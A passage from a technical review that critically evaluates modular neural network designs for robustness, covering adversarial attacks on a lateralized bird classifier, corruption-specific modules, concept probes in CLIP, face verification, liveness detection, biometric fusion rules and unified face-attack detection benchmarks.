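Siddique and colleagues report that their system's largest advantage, 49.22 points, is over ResNet under the strong iterative attack. The attack images were designed for ResNet's own type of network, but for at most one of the system's components. The advantage over VGG, which was also tested on images made for a different network, is 23 points.

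Much of that advantage exists without any attack, because the lateralized system is 19 points more accurate than the best ordinary network on unaltered images. Dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images partly corrects for this. Under the medium iterative attack, the lateralized system kept 80% of its accuracy, VGG kept 84% and AlexNet 82%. Under the strong version, the lateralized system kept 71%, AlexNet 70% and VGG 62%. The lateralized system had a clear advantage by this measure only under the weaker FGSM attack, where it kept 54% and AlexNet, the next best, kept 45%.

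The ordinary networks also performed poorly for this dataset. ResNet scored 57.35% on unaltered pictures, while the standard network that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB reached 82 to 83%, which is also better than the lateralized system. Some of the lateralized system's advantage may therefore come from being compared with badly trained networks.

The published attack settings also raise doubts. The medium and strong iterative attacks have limits of 18/255 and 50/255, but both take ten steps of size 1. Neither could then change a pixel value by more than 10, so they would be the same attack. Since their results differ considerably, at least one setting is probably wrong. The strong FGSM attack's limit of 150/255 is high enough to erase the picture, so the low scores in that row mean little.

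The journal version of the study, *Lateralized Learning for Multi-class Visual Classification Tasks* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2026), reports the same margins. The lateralized system also learned from labels for the positions of the birds' parts, which the ordinary networks did not use, so these labels may explain some of its advantage.

### How an attacker could skip the second phase

Siddique and colleagues argue that an attacker must disrupt both the parts and the whole to fool the system. They do not describe an attack on the complete system in either the cat-and-dog study or the bird study, so this argument remains untested.

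The second phase runs only when the part networks and the whole-image network disagree, so an attacker who knows the design could bypass it by making them agree. For example, the attacker could try to make both label a fish crow as a blue jay.

1. They search for one small change that makes the whole-image network and most of the part networks answer "blue jay". All these networks are differentiable, so one gradient search can cover them together.
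2. The part total and the whole-image network now agree, so the system returns "blue jay" and stops.
3. The random forests, which block gradients and would be the hardest component to attack directly, never judge the picture.

In the northern waterthrush example, the attack failed because it fooled the whole-image network but not the part networks. An attack on both would be harder, but such attacks have broken other combinations of undefended networks. The bird networks all started from the same pre-trained ResNet50 and received the same pixels, so they probably share many weaknesses.

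The second phase isn't independent of the first either, because it uses the first phase's networks to locate the parts. An attacker who makes those networks mislocate the beak can cause the random forests to evaluate a patch of sky instead.

Skipping the second phase saves computation on easy images. The five networks for cats and dogs take no longer than one if they run in parallel, but the second phase doubles the running time. Running the second phase on every image, or at least on a random sample, would mean that an attacker could not count on avoiding it.

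### One module for each kind of image damage

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, divided a network by type of image corruption, such as blur or noise, rather than by object part. They didn't study attacks, so their results don't measure resistance to them.

Mason and colleagues used six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. They trained the classifiers on unaltered images and on images with one corruption each, then tested whether they could recognise images with two to six corruptions at once. The order matters, since blurring an image and then adding noise gives a different result from doing the reverse. They tested 160 combinations: all 30 ordered pairs, 40 sets of three, and 30 each of four, five and six.

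They compared three methods. The first trains one network on all seven kinds of image together. The second does the same but also encourages the network to represent a picture in the same way whatever the corruption. For each pair of versions of a picture, it adds the term

−log( exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s′/τ) )

to the training error. Here s is the similarity between the network's internal features for the two versions, the values s′ are similarities to other pictures, and τ is a constant, set to 0.15. The term is small when the two versions look alike to the network and other pictures look different.

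The third method is modular. Mason and colleagues first train a network on unaltered images and freeze it. For each corruption, they then train a small set of extra layers to turn the features of a corrupted image into those of the original. They try inserting these layers at every position, train each option for five rounds, and keep the position that gives the highest accuracy. If a test image is both blurred and inverted, the system applies the blur module and the inversion module one after the other.

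The tests covered handwritten characters (47 classes), CIFAR-10 and photographs of 388 people's faces. All three methods did almost as well on single corruptions as a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell with each added corruption, and with five or six corruptions the two undivided networks rarely did better than guessing. The modular network had the highest average accuracy in every group of combinations except pairs of corruptions on faces, where the second method was slightly better.

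The second method improved only a little on ordinary training. On handwritten characters, networks that represented the single corruptions more similarly were no better at recognising images with combined corruptions. Learning to ignore each corruption separately therefore doesn't seem to teach a network to ignore several at once.

But in this comparison, only the modular network receives a list of the corruptions in each test image, which it needs to apply the right modules. A fairer comparison would give an undivided network the same list as an extra input. In practice, the system would need another network to identify the corruptions, and an attacker could then try to fool that network into choosing the wrong modules.

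The advantage also varies with the random starting point of training. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and used the most instructive run for their main results. In another run, the modular network did much worse on faces, mainly because the procedure had put the modules in different places. Module position hardly affected accuracy on single corruptions, so that accuracy was a poor guide to which positions would work for combinations.

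Another design divided the work more completely, using a separate network for each corruption to repair the image before a classifier saw it. Even without an attacker, the extra separation did not always help. The design did relatively poorly when there were two or three corruptions, but often beat all the other methods when there were more.

### Part detectors inside a single network

An undivided network may already contain something like modules. Networks trained to identify dog breeds develop internal detectors for snouts and for ears, although nobody labels these parts. Both features help identify the breed, so a network that uses both can do better than one that relies on a single feature. More surprisingly, networks often learn several ways to solve a task even when one would be enough.

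One experiment tested this by mixing two kinds of image. Researchers gave random black-and-white patterns labels from 0 to 9, then averaged each pattern with a handwritten digit that had the same label. A network could solve the task from the digit or the pattern alone. After training on the mixtures, it labelled about 95% of them correctly. It also labelled more than half of the digits and more than half of the patterns correctly when given them separately. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned to use both the digits and the patterns.

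The researchers then tried to remove one method without damaging the other. They looked for directions in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the error sharply. If v is such a direction for patterns, and the rows of V are the most important directions for digits, the parameter change

Δθ = t × (I − VᵀV) v

keeps only the part of v that is at right angles to the directions in V. I is the identity matrix, and t sets the size of the change. Changing the parameters in this way destroyed the network's ability to recognise patterns but largely preserved its ability to recognise digits, and the reverse also worked.

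This is evidence that an undivided network can contain partly independent modules. However, the network in the removal test had received extra training on separate digits and patterns, which may have made its two methods easier to separate. The task was also designed to have two solutions, so the snout and ear detectors in a dog classifier may overlap much more.

In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark trained networks with a penalty that favours few, short connections. When a task had several solutions, the networks developed separate circuits for them and combined the results in a kind of vote. This resembles a modular classifier with a combiner, except that the modules develop during training instead of being designed by an engineer.

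Detectors that are independent inside the network may still fail together under attack. The experiment changed the network's parameters, whereas an attacker changes the pixels, which all the detectors share. Ordinary networks score about 0% under AutoAttack despite any part detectors they have developed.

A sticker over the snout might be different, because it leaves the ears visible. But in ordinary training photographs, the snout and ears almost always indicate the same breed, so training gives the network few examples of how to choose between them when they conflict. KEMLP had the same problem until its designers added artificial errors to the training data.

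### Reading concepts from a classifier under attack

Researchers have also looked inside a classifier to see which features an attack changes. They used CLIP's image network, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, to classify 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables. For each layer and each concept, such as "yellow" or "sphere", they trained a linear probe. This is a simple model that estimates whether the concept is present from a weighted sum of the layer's features:

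P(concept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of features, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and constant. The probes only read the network. Unlike in a concept bottleneck model, the classifier doesn't use their outputs.

The researchers then altered a picture of a lemon, using an iterative version of FGSM, until the classifier labelled it a tomato. In the last layer, the probability of "ovaloid", the lemon's shape, gradually fell, while that of "sphere", the tomato's shape, rose. The probability of "sphere" did not change in layers 0 and 6. When the target was a banana, the probability of "yellow" stayed the same in layers 0, 6 and 11. When the attack went from tomato to lemon, "sphere" disappeared from the last layer.

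One interpretation is that the attack changes the concepts that distinguish the two fruits and leaves alone those they share. This would fit the theory of Ilyas and colleagues that attacks exploit features that really predict the label, and it would mean that the attack does more than add meaningless noise to the network's features.

The probes can't establish this, though, because shape and type of fruit are closely linked in the data. A probe trained to find "ovaloid" may partly detect "lemon". If so, its output would fall whenever the network stopped detecting a lemon, even if the network's representation of shape had not changed. The researchers were unsure whether their probes measured the intended concepts. A better test would be to change the features in the direction of the "sphere" probe and check whether the label changes.

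The difference between early and late layers is also uncertain. The "sphere" probe worked better in later layers even on unaltered images, so its output may have stayed constant in layer 0 because it couldn't detect the shape there. "Yellow" was readable in every layer, but the banana attack would not be expected to change it. Tracking "yellow" and "red" during the attack from lemon to tomato would avoid both problems, because the early layers represent these colours and the two fruits differ in them.

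The published examples cover only a few pairs of fruit. They show that an attack can change the probes' readings in the last layer without changing the early layers, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it happens with other networks and attacks.

The researchers suggest detecting attacks by looking for concepts that appear or vanish suddenly between layers. In one attacked image, the probability of a concept was 0.35 in layer 4, 0.8 in layer 8 and 0 in layer 10. The researchers did not measure how many attacks this method would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. It would also require labelling the relevant concepts in advance.

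An attacker who knew about the probes could include them in the search for an image that changes the label while keeping the layers consistent. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble relied on a similar difference between early and late layers and lost most of its accuracy when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the complete system.

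## Face verification and fake faces shown to the camera

Face verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, for example to confirm that whoever is trying to unlock a phone is its owner. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can spoof the check by holding a photograph of the owner up to the camera.

Having several networks each check part of the face does not protect against a good photograph, because every feature in the photograph is correct. A separate detector for fakes helps if the fakes resemble those in its training data. Checking a second trait, such as a fingerprint, helps less than designers once assumed. In tests of ten ways to combine a face with a fingerprint, a forged fingerprint alone fooled the system in 18 to 54% of attempts.

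### Separate networks for the eyes, nose and mouth

Dammu, Chalamala and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Robust Face Verification*, built a face verifier with four modules, for the eyes, the nose, the mouth and the rest of the face. It compares a new photograph with a stored one in four steps:

1. In each module, an encoder turns each photograph into a short list of numbers that describes its part of the face.
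2. A comparison network refines both lists in the same way.
3. The module subtracts one list from the other, which gives a list of differences.
4. A small decision network receives the differences from all four modules and answers "same person" or "different people".

The researchers first trained each encoder with a decoder that used the encoder's list to redraw one part of the face. For the nose module, the target was the original photograph with everything except the nose blanked out. They then froze the encoders, replaced the decoders with the comparison networks, and trained these to give small differences for the same person and large ones for different people. Finally, they trained the decision network.

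Unlike KEMLP's border detectors, the nose encoder still receives the whole picture, so a change to the cheek can alter its output.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, the system classified 98.5% of pairs correctly, while the best whole-face networks exceed 99%. Each module alone was much less accurate, at 80.8% for the eyes, 73.2% for the nose, 74.5% for the mouth and 78.3% for the rest. If each module gave a yes-or-no output and their errors were independent, the best weighting of those outputs would reach only about 88%. The decision network therefore probably uses details that a single yes-or-no output per module leaves out. This weakens the system's explanations, which colour each part of the face according to its overall distance from the same part in the other picture.

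Dammu and colleagues compared the system with FaceNet, a well-known monolithic network, using three attacks that alter the new photograph. FFGSM is a variant of the one-step FGSM attack, and DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest point where the answer changes. The table gives approximate accuracies.

| Attack | FaceNet | Modular system |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | below 20% | nearly 60% |
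| FFGSM, ε = 0.03 | just above 30% | above 60% |
| DeepFool, second step | below 10% | above 70% |

This is weak evidence that modules make face verification robust. Half the pairs in the standard test match, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the modular system is not far above that after a single-step attack. The evaluation did not include many-step PGD, AutoAttack or any attack designed for the four modules. The paper also doesn't specify whether the gradients passed through the complete system.

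The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the modules either. The encoders compress each face into a short list of numbers, and Dammu and colleagues suggest that compression alone may remove some of the attacker's changes. To test that, they would need a single whole-face encoder with the same compression and training.

All three attacks alter pixels directly. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, also covers attacks with physical objects, such as patterned glasses. The modular system may be vulnerable to these, because ordinary glasses already caused errors. In one case, the eye module computed a small distance between two different people who both wore glasses. Because another feature was also similar, the system accepted them as the same person.

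A printed photograph of the right person needs no such trick, because all four modules should report a match.

### Prints, screens and masks

A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric system by showing its sensor a fake, such as a printed face. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, collected 14 kinds of presentation attack that use faces: two kinds of print, three kinds of screen, six kinds of cut photograph and three kinds of mask, made of plaster, resin or a transparent material. In a cut photograph, the attacker cuts out the eyes, and sometimes the nose and mouth, and holds the rest in front of their own face so that the fake has real eyes that blink.

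Modular systems usually address this by adding a liveness detector, a separate classifier that checks whether the camera is facing a live person. It can use features unrelated to identity, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, distorted colours, or moiré patterns, the ripples that appear when a camera films a screen. Some detectors also estimate the depth of the face, or the person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour. A flat print shows the owner's facial features but lacks their depth, and the liveness detector can respond to that difference.

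Engineers could also train one network for both tasks, but the tasks need different information. A recogniser should give the same answer for a face and a photograph of it, while a liveness detector has to tell them apart. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) describes an earlier network that performed poorly because its two outputs shared all their features. Its designers then had to partly separate the tasks within the network, taking liveness features from the middle layers and identity features from the last layer.

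### How the errors of the two components combine

An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines the error rates for detectors of fakes. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects. Researchers often rank detectors by the average of the two:

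ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2

A detector that rejects everyone has an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%, so its ACER is 50%, the same as for random guessing.

Suppose a recogniser wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts 90% of fakes that show the right person. The complete system accepts someone only if the recogniser and the liveness detector both do. If their errors are independent, then

fakes accepted = APCER × 0.90

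genuine users rejected = 1 − (1 − BPCER) × (1 − 0.02)

The table applies these formulas to two detectors from a 2024 competition that Yuan, Liu and colleagues organised and described in *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024). The competition included digital fakes as well as physical ones, so the figures only illustrate the calculation.

| Liveness detector | APCER | BPCER | Fakes accepted by the system | Genuine users rejected by the system |
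|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 2% |
| First place | 0.93% | 3.75% | 0.83% | 5.7% |
| Fifth place | 0.26% | 34.01% | 0.23% | 35.3% |

This is the same trade-off as in the three-detector calculation for stop signs. The fifth-placed detector lets through the fewest fakes, but it also rejects real faces a third of the time, which would make it unusable for unlocking a phone.

Dependence between the two components' errors makes little difference in this example. Even if every fake that passed the liveness detector also matched the owner, the system would accept 0.93% of fakes instead of 0.83%. The recogniser stops so few fakes that the liveness detector provides almost all the protection. If an unfamiliar kind of mask raised the detector's APCER to 40%, the system would accept about 36% of those masks.

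If each attempt has a 0.83% chance of success and the results are independent, someone with 100 different fakes would have about a 57% chance of getting in. Even a good detector therefore needs a limit on failed attempts.

### Forging one trait out of two

A multibiometric system checks several traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. A matcher for each trait scores how closely the sample fits the stored one, and a fusion rule combines the scores. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes the common belief that such systems are safer because an attacker would have to forge every trait.

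Ricardo Rodrigues, Lee Luan Ling and Venu Govindaraju challenged this belief in 2009. According to *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016), they showed that forging a single trait can be enough. They assumed that a fake gets the same scores as the real trait, so they simulated fakes by replacing the impostors' scores for one trait with scores drawn from genuine users.

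One widely used fusion rule, the likelihood ratio, shows how this can happen:

ratio = (probability of these scores for a genuine user) / (probability of these scores for an impostor)

Suppose an attacker's forged fingerprint gets a score that is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors. He shows his own face, which gets a score 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. If the two traits are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 10,000 / 20 = 500 in favor of a genuine user. A system that accepts any ratio above 1 would let him in, although his face clearly doesn't match.

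Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two safer fusion rules, one based on the likelihood ratio and one on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. As *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) explains, both take into account the quality of each sample and how secure each trait is. The revised likelihood ratio includes successful forgers among the impostors. Let r be the share of impostors who try to forge something, divided equally among those who forge the fingerprint, the face or both. If c₁ and c₂ are the chances that a forged fingerprint and a forged face fail, the share of impostors who succeed with the fingerprint alone is

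(r/3) × (1 − c₁) × (1 + c₂)

With r = 0.3, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.8, this is 0.09. A perfect fingerprint score is now at most about 11 (1/0.09) times as common among genuine users as among these impostors. The ratio for the attacker drops from 500 to about 0.55, so the system rejects him. It also rejects a genuine user whose face gets an equally poor score, perhaps because of bad lighting.

### How good real fakes are

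Biggio, Fumera, Gian Luca Marcialis and Fabio Roli, working with Zahid Akhtar, later tested actual fakes and found that the assumption made in 2009 was usually too pessimistic. Most fakes scored somewhere between a genuine user and an impostor. Biggio and colleagues model this as

score of a fake = α × (score of a genuine user) + (1 − α) × (score of an impostor)

where α varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one fake to the next. If a genuine user scores 0.8, an impostor scores 0.2 and α is 0.4, the fake scores 0.44. The 2009 assumption corresponds to an α of 1 for every fake.

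| Fakes | Average α | Share of fakes with α above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints in alginate, or in silicone from a 2009 test | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Fingerprints in gelatin | 0.23 | 12.33% |
| Fingerprints in latex, or in silicone from a 2011 test | 0.40 | 35.67% |
| Face photographs taken without the person's help, or 3D masks | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Printed face photographs taken with the person's help | 0.78 | 89.83% |
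| A second set of face photographs taken with the person's help | 0.91 | 98.75% |

The last column measures how closely the fakes resemble real traits, not how often they succeed, which also depends on the matcher and its threshold. The masks came from a single dataset with 17 people, so their low value doesn't show that masks are harmless. The 2009 assumption was nearly right for good photographs of faces.

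### Why the fusion rule matters

Biggio and colleagues then compared ten fusion rules on fakes they had not used to build the model. They randomly paired fingerprints from 500 fingers with faces from 50 people. The fake fingerprints, made from materials including gelatin, silicone and Play-Doh, were all produced with the owner's cooperation, which is the worst case for the defender. The fake faces were bent printed photos, printed photos with the eyes cut out, and videos on a mobile device.

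The researchers set each rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The table shows how often seven of the rules accepted an impostor. The last two rules account for possible forgery using the researchers' own model of fake scores, and the final one is a classifier they trained partly on simulated fakes.

| Fusion rule | No fake | Forged fingerprint, own face | Forged face, own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
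| Sum of the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Revised ratio of Rodrigues and colleagues | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Ratio with modelled fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| Classifier trained with modelled fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

Forging one trait was often enough to get an impostor accepted, though almost none got in without a fake. The results varied greatly across the 25 runs, with a standard deviation of 12 to 28 points for forged fingerprints, so small differences between rules mean little. The comparison also includes no single-trait system, so we can't tell from it how much protection the second trait adds.

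Most rules were more vulnerable to forged fingerprints because the fingerprint matcher was more accurate. A rule that does well on unforged samples gives the more accurate matcher more influence, which makes that matcher a better target. KEMLP's combiner had the same weakness when trained only on unaltered images.

The revised ratio did worse than the ordinary one against forged fingerprints. Biggio and colleagues attribute the poor results of such rules to the assumption that every fake is perfect. They chose the share of each attack type themselves, so their rule is not quite the one Rodrigues and colleagues would have used.

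The lower-score rule performed worst against forged fingerprints. This was the most surprising result, because the rule requires both traits to score above the same threshold and so should be the hardest to fool with one fake. It performed worst because the system may reject only a limited number of genuine users. In this example, each threshold is just low enough to admit a genuine user in poor light.

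| Person | Face | Fingerprint | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user in poor light | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.285 | 0.30 |
| Attacker with a forged fingerprint | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.245 | 0.35 |
| Impostor without a fake | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.32 |

The sum and product rules can accept the genuine user and still reject both impostors, because the user's excellent fingerprint makes up for the poor picture of the face. The lower-score rule doesn't count the fingerprint, so its threshold has to drop to 0.30, which lets both impostors in. A rule that seems strict can thus become lax once designers adjust it to accept genuine users. Separate thresholds for the two traits might avoid some of this problem.

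The best rule depends on which forgeries the designer expects. When Biggio and colleagues assumed that half of all impostors used no fake, a quarter forged one trait and a quarter forged the other, the product rule did best, accepting 7.1% of impostors. The lower-score rule accepted 17.6%. Against simulated attacks with the strongest fakes, the classifier trained with modelled fakes did best, accepting 14.0% compared with 17.1% for the product rule.

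### Separate detectors for physical and digital fakes

Physical attacks present a fake face to the camera. Digital attacks alter or replace the captured image, for example by swapping one face for another, animating a photograph or adding an adversarial perturbation. Researchers mostly developed separate detectors for the two kinds of attack, and now disagree about whether one model should handle both.

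Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, argue that running separate models for physical and digital attacks takes more computation and time. Liu and colleagues add that separately trained detectors cope badly with unknown or hybrid attacks. For instance, someone could play a face-swapped video to the camera on a phone, which combines a digital manipulation with a physical fake. The argument for separate detectors is that physical and digital attacks leave different traces. A moiré pattern helps detect a screen, but not a face swap that was never shown on one.

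*Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2021) made the most direct comparison. Its dataset had about 342,000 genuine images and 448,000 attacks of 25 types: 13 physical, six adversarial and six other digital manipulations. Deb, Liu and Jain measured how many attacks each detector caught while wrongly flagging 0.2% of genuine images.

Detectors built for one type of attack did well only on that type. A detector for adversarial faces caught 99.91% of them, but only 22.28% of the other digital manipulations and 0.58% of the physical fakes. A detector for these digital manipulations caught 94.57% of them, but only 9.49% of the adversarial faces.

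Combining the scores of three specialists worked better than training one existing detector on all 25 types. The researchers' own design, UniFAD, did better still and caught 94.73% of all attacks. UniFAD is a single network with modules inside it, which the researchers built in two stages:

1. They trained an ordinary network on all the attacks and averaged its internal features for each type. An algorithm then grouped the types with similar averages.
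2. They trained a new network whose early layers serve every type. After these layers, the network splits into branches, each of which separates genuine faces from one group of attacks. A final layer combines the branches' scores.

All the parts learn together, with the training error

total error = error of the final score + sum of the branches' errors

The groups did not match the usual categories. Some digital manipulations resembled adversarial faces more than they resembled other digital manipulations, probably because the same type of image generator had produced both. Building one module for each category would therefore have separated similar attacks.

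The ranking suggests that dividing the work among modules helps and that training them together helps further. But the specialists were existing detectors with different designs, so part of UniFAD's advantage may have other causes.

The comparison also depends on the limit on false alarms. If a system raises an alarm whenever any of three specialists does, and each specialist wrongly flags 0.2% of genuine images, the system's false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.6%, however their errors overlap. The system would catch at least 99.91% of the adversarial faces and 94.57% of the digital manipulations. Separate detectors might therefore be competitive for a designer who can accept three times as many false alarms, provided the physical specialist is good enough.

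### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Fang and colleagues criticise earlier collections, including the one behind UniFAD, for merging datasets that show different people. A network could then learn to recognise the people or the backgrounds instead of the fakes. Their benchmark, UniAttackData, has about 27,000 fakes as well as genuine videos of 1,800 people. The fakes include two kinds of physical attack and 12 kinds of digital attack on those same people.

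The first test uses both physical and digital attacks for training and testing. In one part of the second test, the detector trains on digital attacks and has to recognise physical ones, and in the other part it does the reverse. The table shows the average error rate (ACER), and the figure for the second test is the mean of its two parts.

| Detector | Original purpose | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks |
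|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | general images | 1.35% | 34.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | general images | 5.92% | 33.69% |
| Auxiliary | physical fakes | 1.13% | 42.98% |
| CDCN | physical fakes | 1.40% | 34.33% |
| FFD | digital fakes | 2.01% | 44.20% |
| UniAttackDetection | both | 0.52% | 22.42% |

UniAttackDetection, designed by Fang and colleagues, adapts the image-and-text model CLIP and learns from descriptions such as "real face" and "spoof face". It did best in both tests, but its error rate of 22.42% is far too high for unlocking a phone. Its results on the two parts of the second test differed by at least 15 points, so one part must be much harder than the other.

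Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors designed for one kind of attack adapt too closely to it. The results for Auxiliary and FFD support this, but CDCN did about as well as the general ResNet-50. The comparison also doesn't test separate detectors working together, because every network in the table worked alone and was trained on the same attacks.

Part of the error on unfamiliar attacks comes from the threshold, which the researchers chose on a development set. In the second test, that set contained only the familiar kind of attack. With a threshold that equalised the two types of error on the test images, ResNet-50's error rate would have been 19.48% instead of 34.60%. Nobody can choose the threshold this way in practice, because it requires examples of the attack in advance.

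The same problem appeared in the competition that Yuan and colleagues ran on UniAttackData. The seventh-placed team's scores separated fakes from genuine faces very well, with an area under the curve of 98.3%, but its threshold rejected 53.9% of genuine faces. Of the 13 finalists, the first three had average error rates of 2.3%, 3.4% and 5.5%, the fourth had 16.2%, and the last had 52.1%, which is worse than guessing.

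The winning team used an ordinary ResNet-50, which shows how much the training data matters. For the test on unfamiliar physical fakes, the team added artificial moiré patterns to its training images. For unfamiliar digital fakes, it distorted genuine faces and blended them back into the pictures. The attacks were less unfamiliar than the rules intended, because the team knew what kind to expect and could imitate it. Training on imitations is a sensible defence against known methods, but it doesn't show how the detector would do against a method nobody had thought of.

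### One model with specialists inside

In 2025, Liu and colleagues released a larger benchmark, UniAttackDataPlus, with 2,875 people, 54 kinds of attack and about 697,000 videos. In one of its tests, detectors train on flat physical fakes, edited faces and adversarial changes, and are then tested on masks and faces made by image generators, which are absent from their training data.

Liu and colleagues argue that no single boundary can separate genuine faces from such varied fakes. Their model, HiPTune, arranges learned settings in a tree, from broad categories of attack to individual methods, and selects the most suitable for each image. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) makes the same criticism of models that use a single criterion.

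Other recent designs also divide the work inside one model. *SUEDE* (2025) proposes replacing several separate detectors with one model that contains shared experts, which are small networks within the larger one. *MS-MFAD* (2026) describes an earlier model that combines experts in a similar way, and notes that unified detectors still explain their decisions poorly. *UniShield* (2026) instead uses richer labels, adding about 52,000 questions and answers about attacks to UniAttackData, and tests whether a model can name the type of fake as well as detect it.

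In practice, engineers therefore often choose between specialists that they train and run separately and specialists that share a model. Sharing saves computation but makes it harder to replace one specialist without affecting the others.

UniAttackData is still in use, and *DINO-VPT* (2026) describes it as the largest unified dataset of its kind, although UniAttackDataPlus is about 24 times larger. Both datasets contain adversarial examples, but these are stored files that are the same for every detector, so low error rates on these benchmarks don't measure resistance to an adaptive attack.
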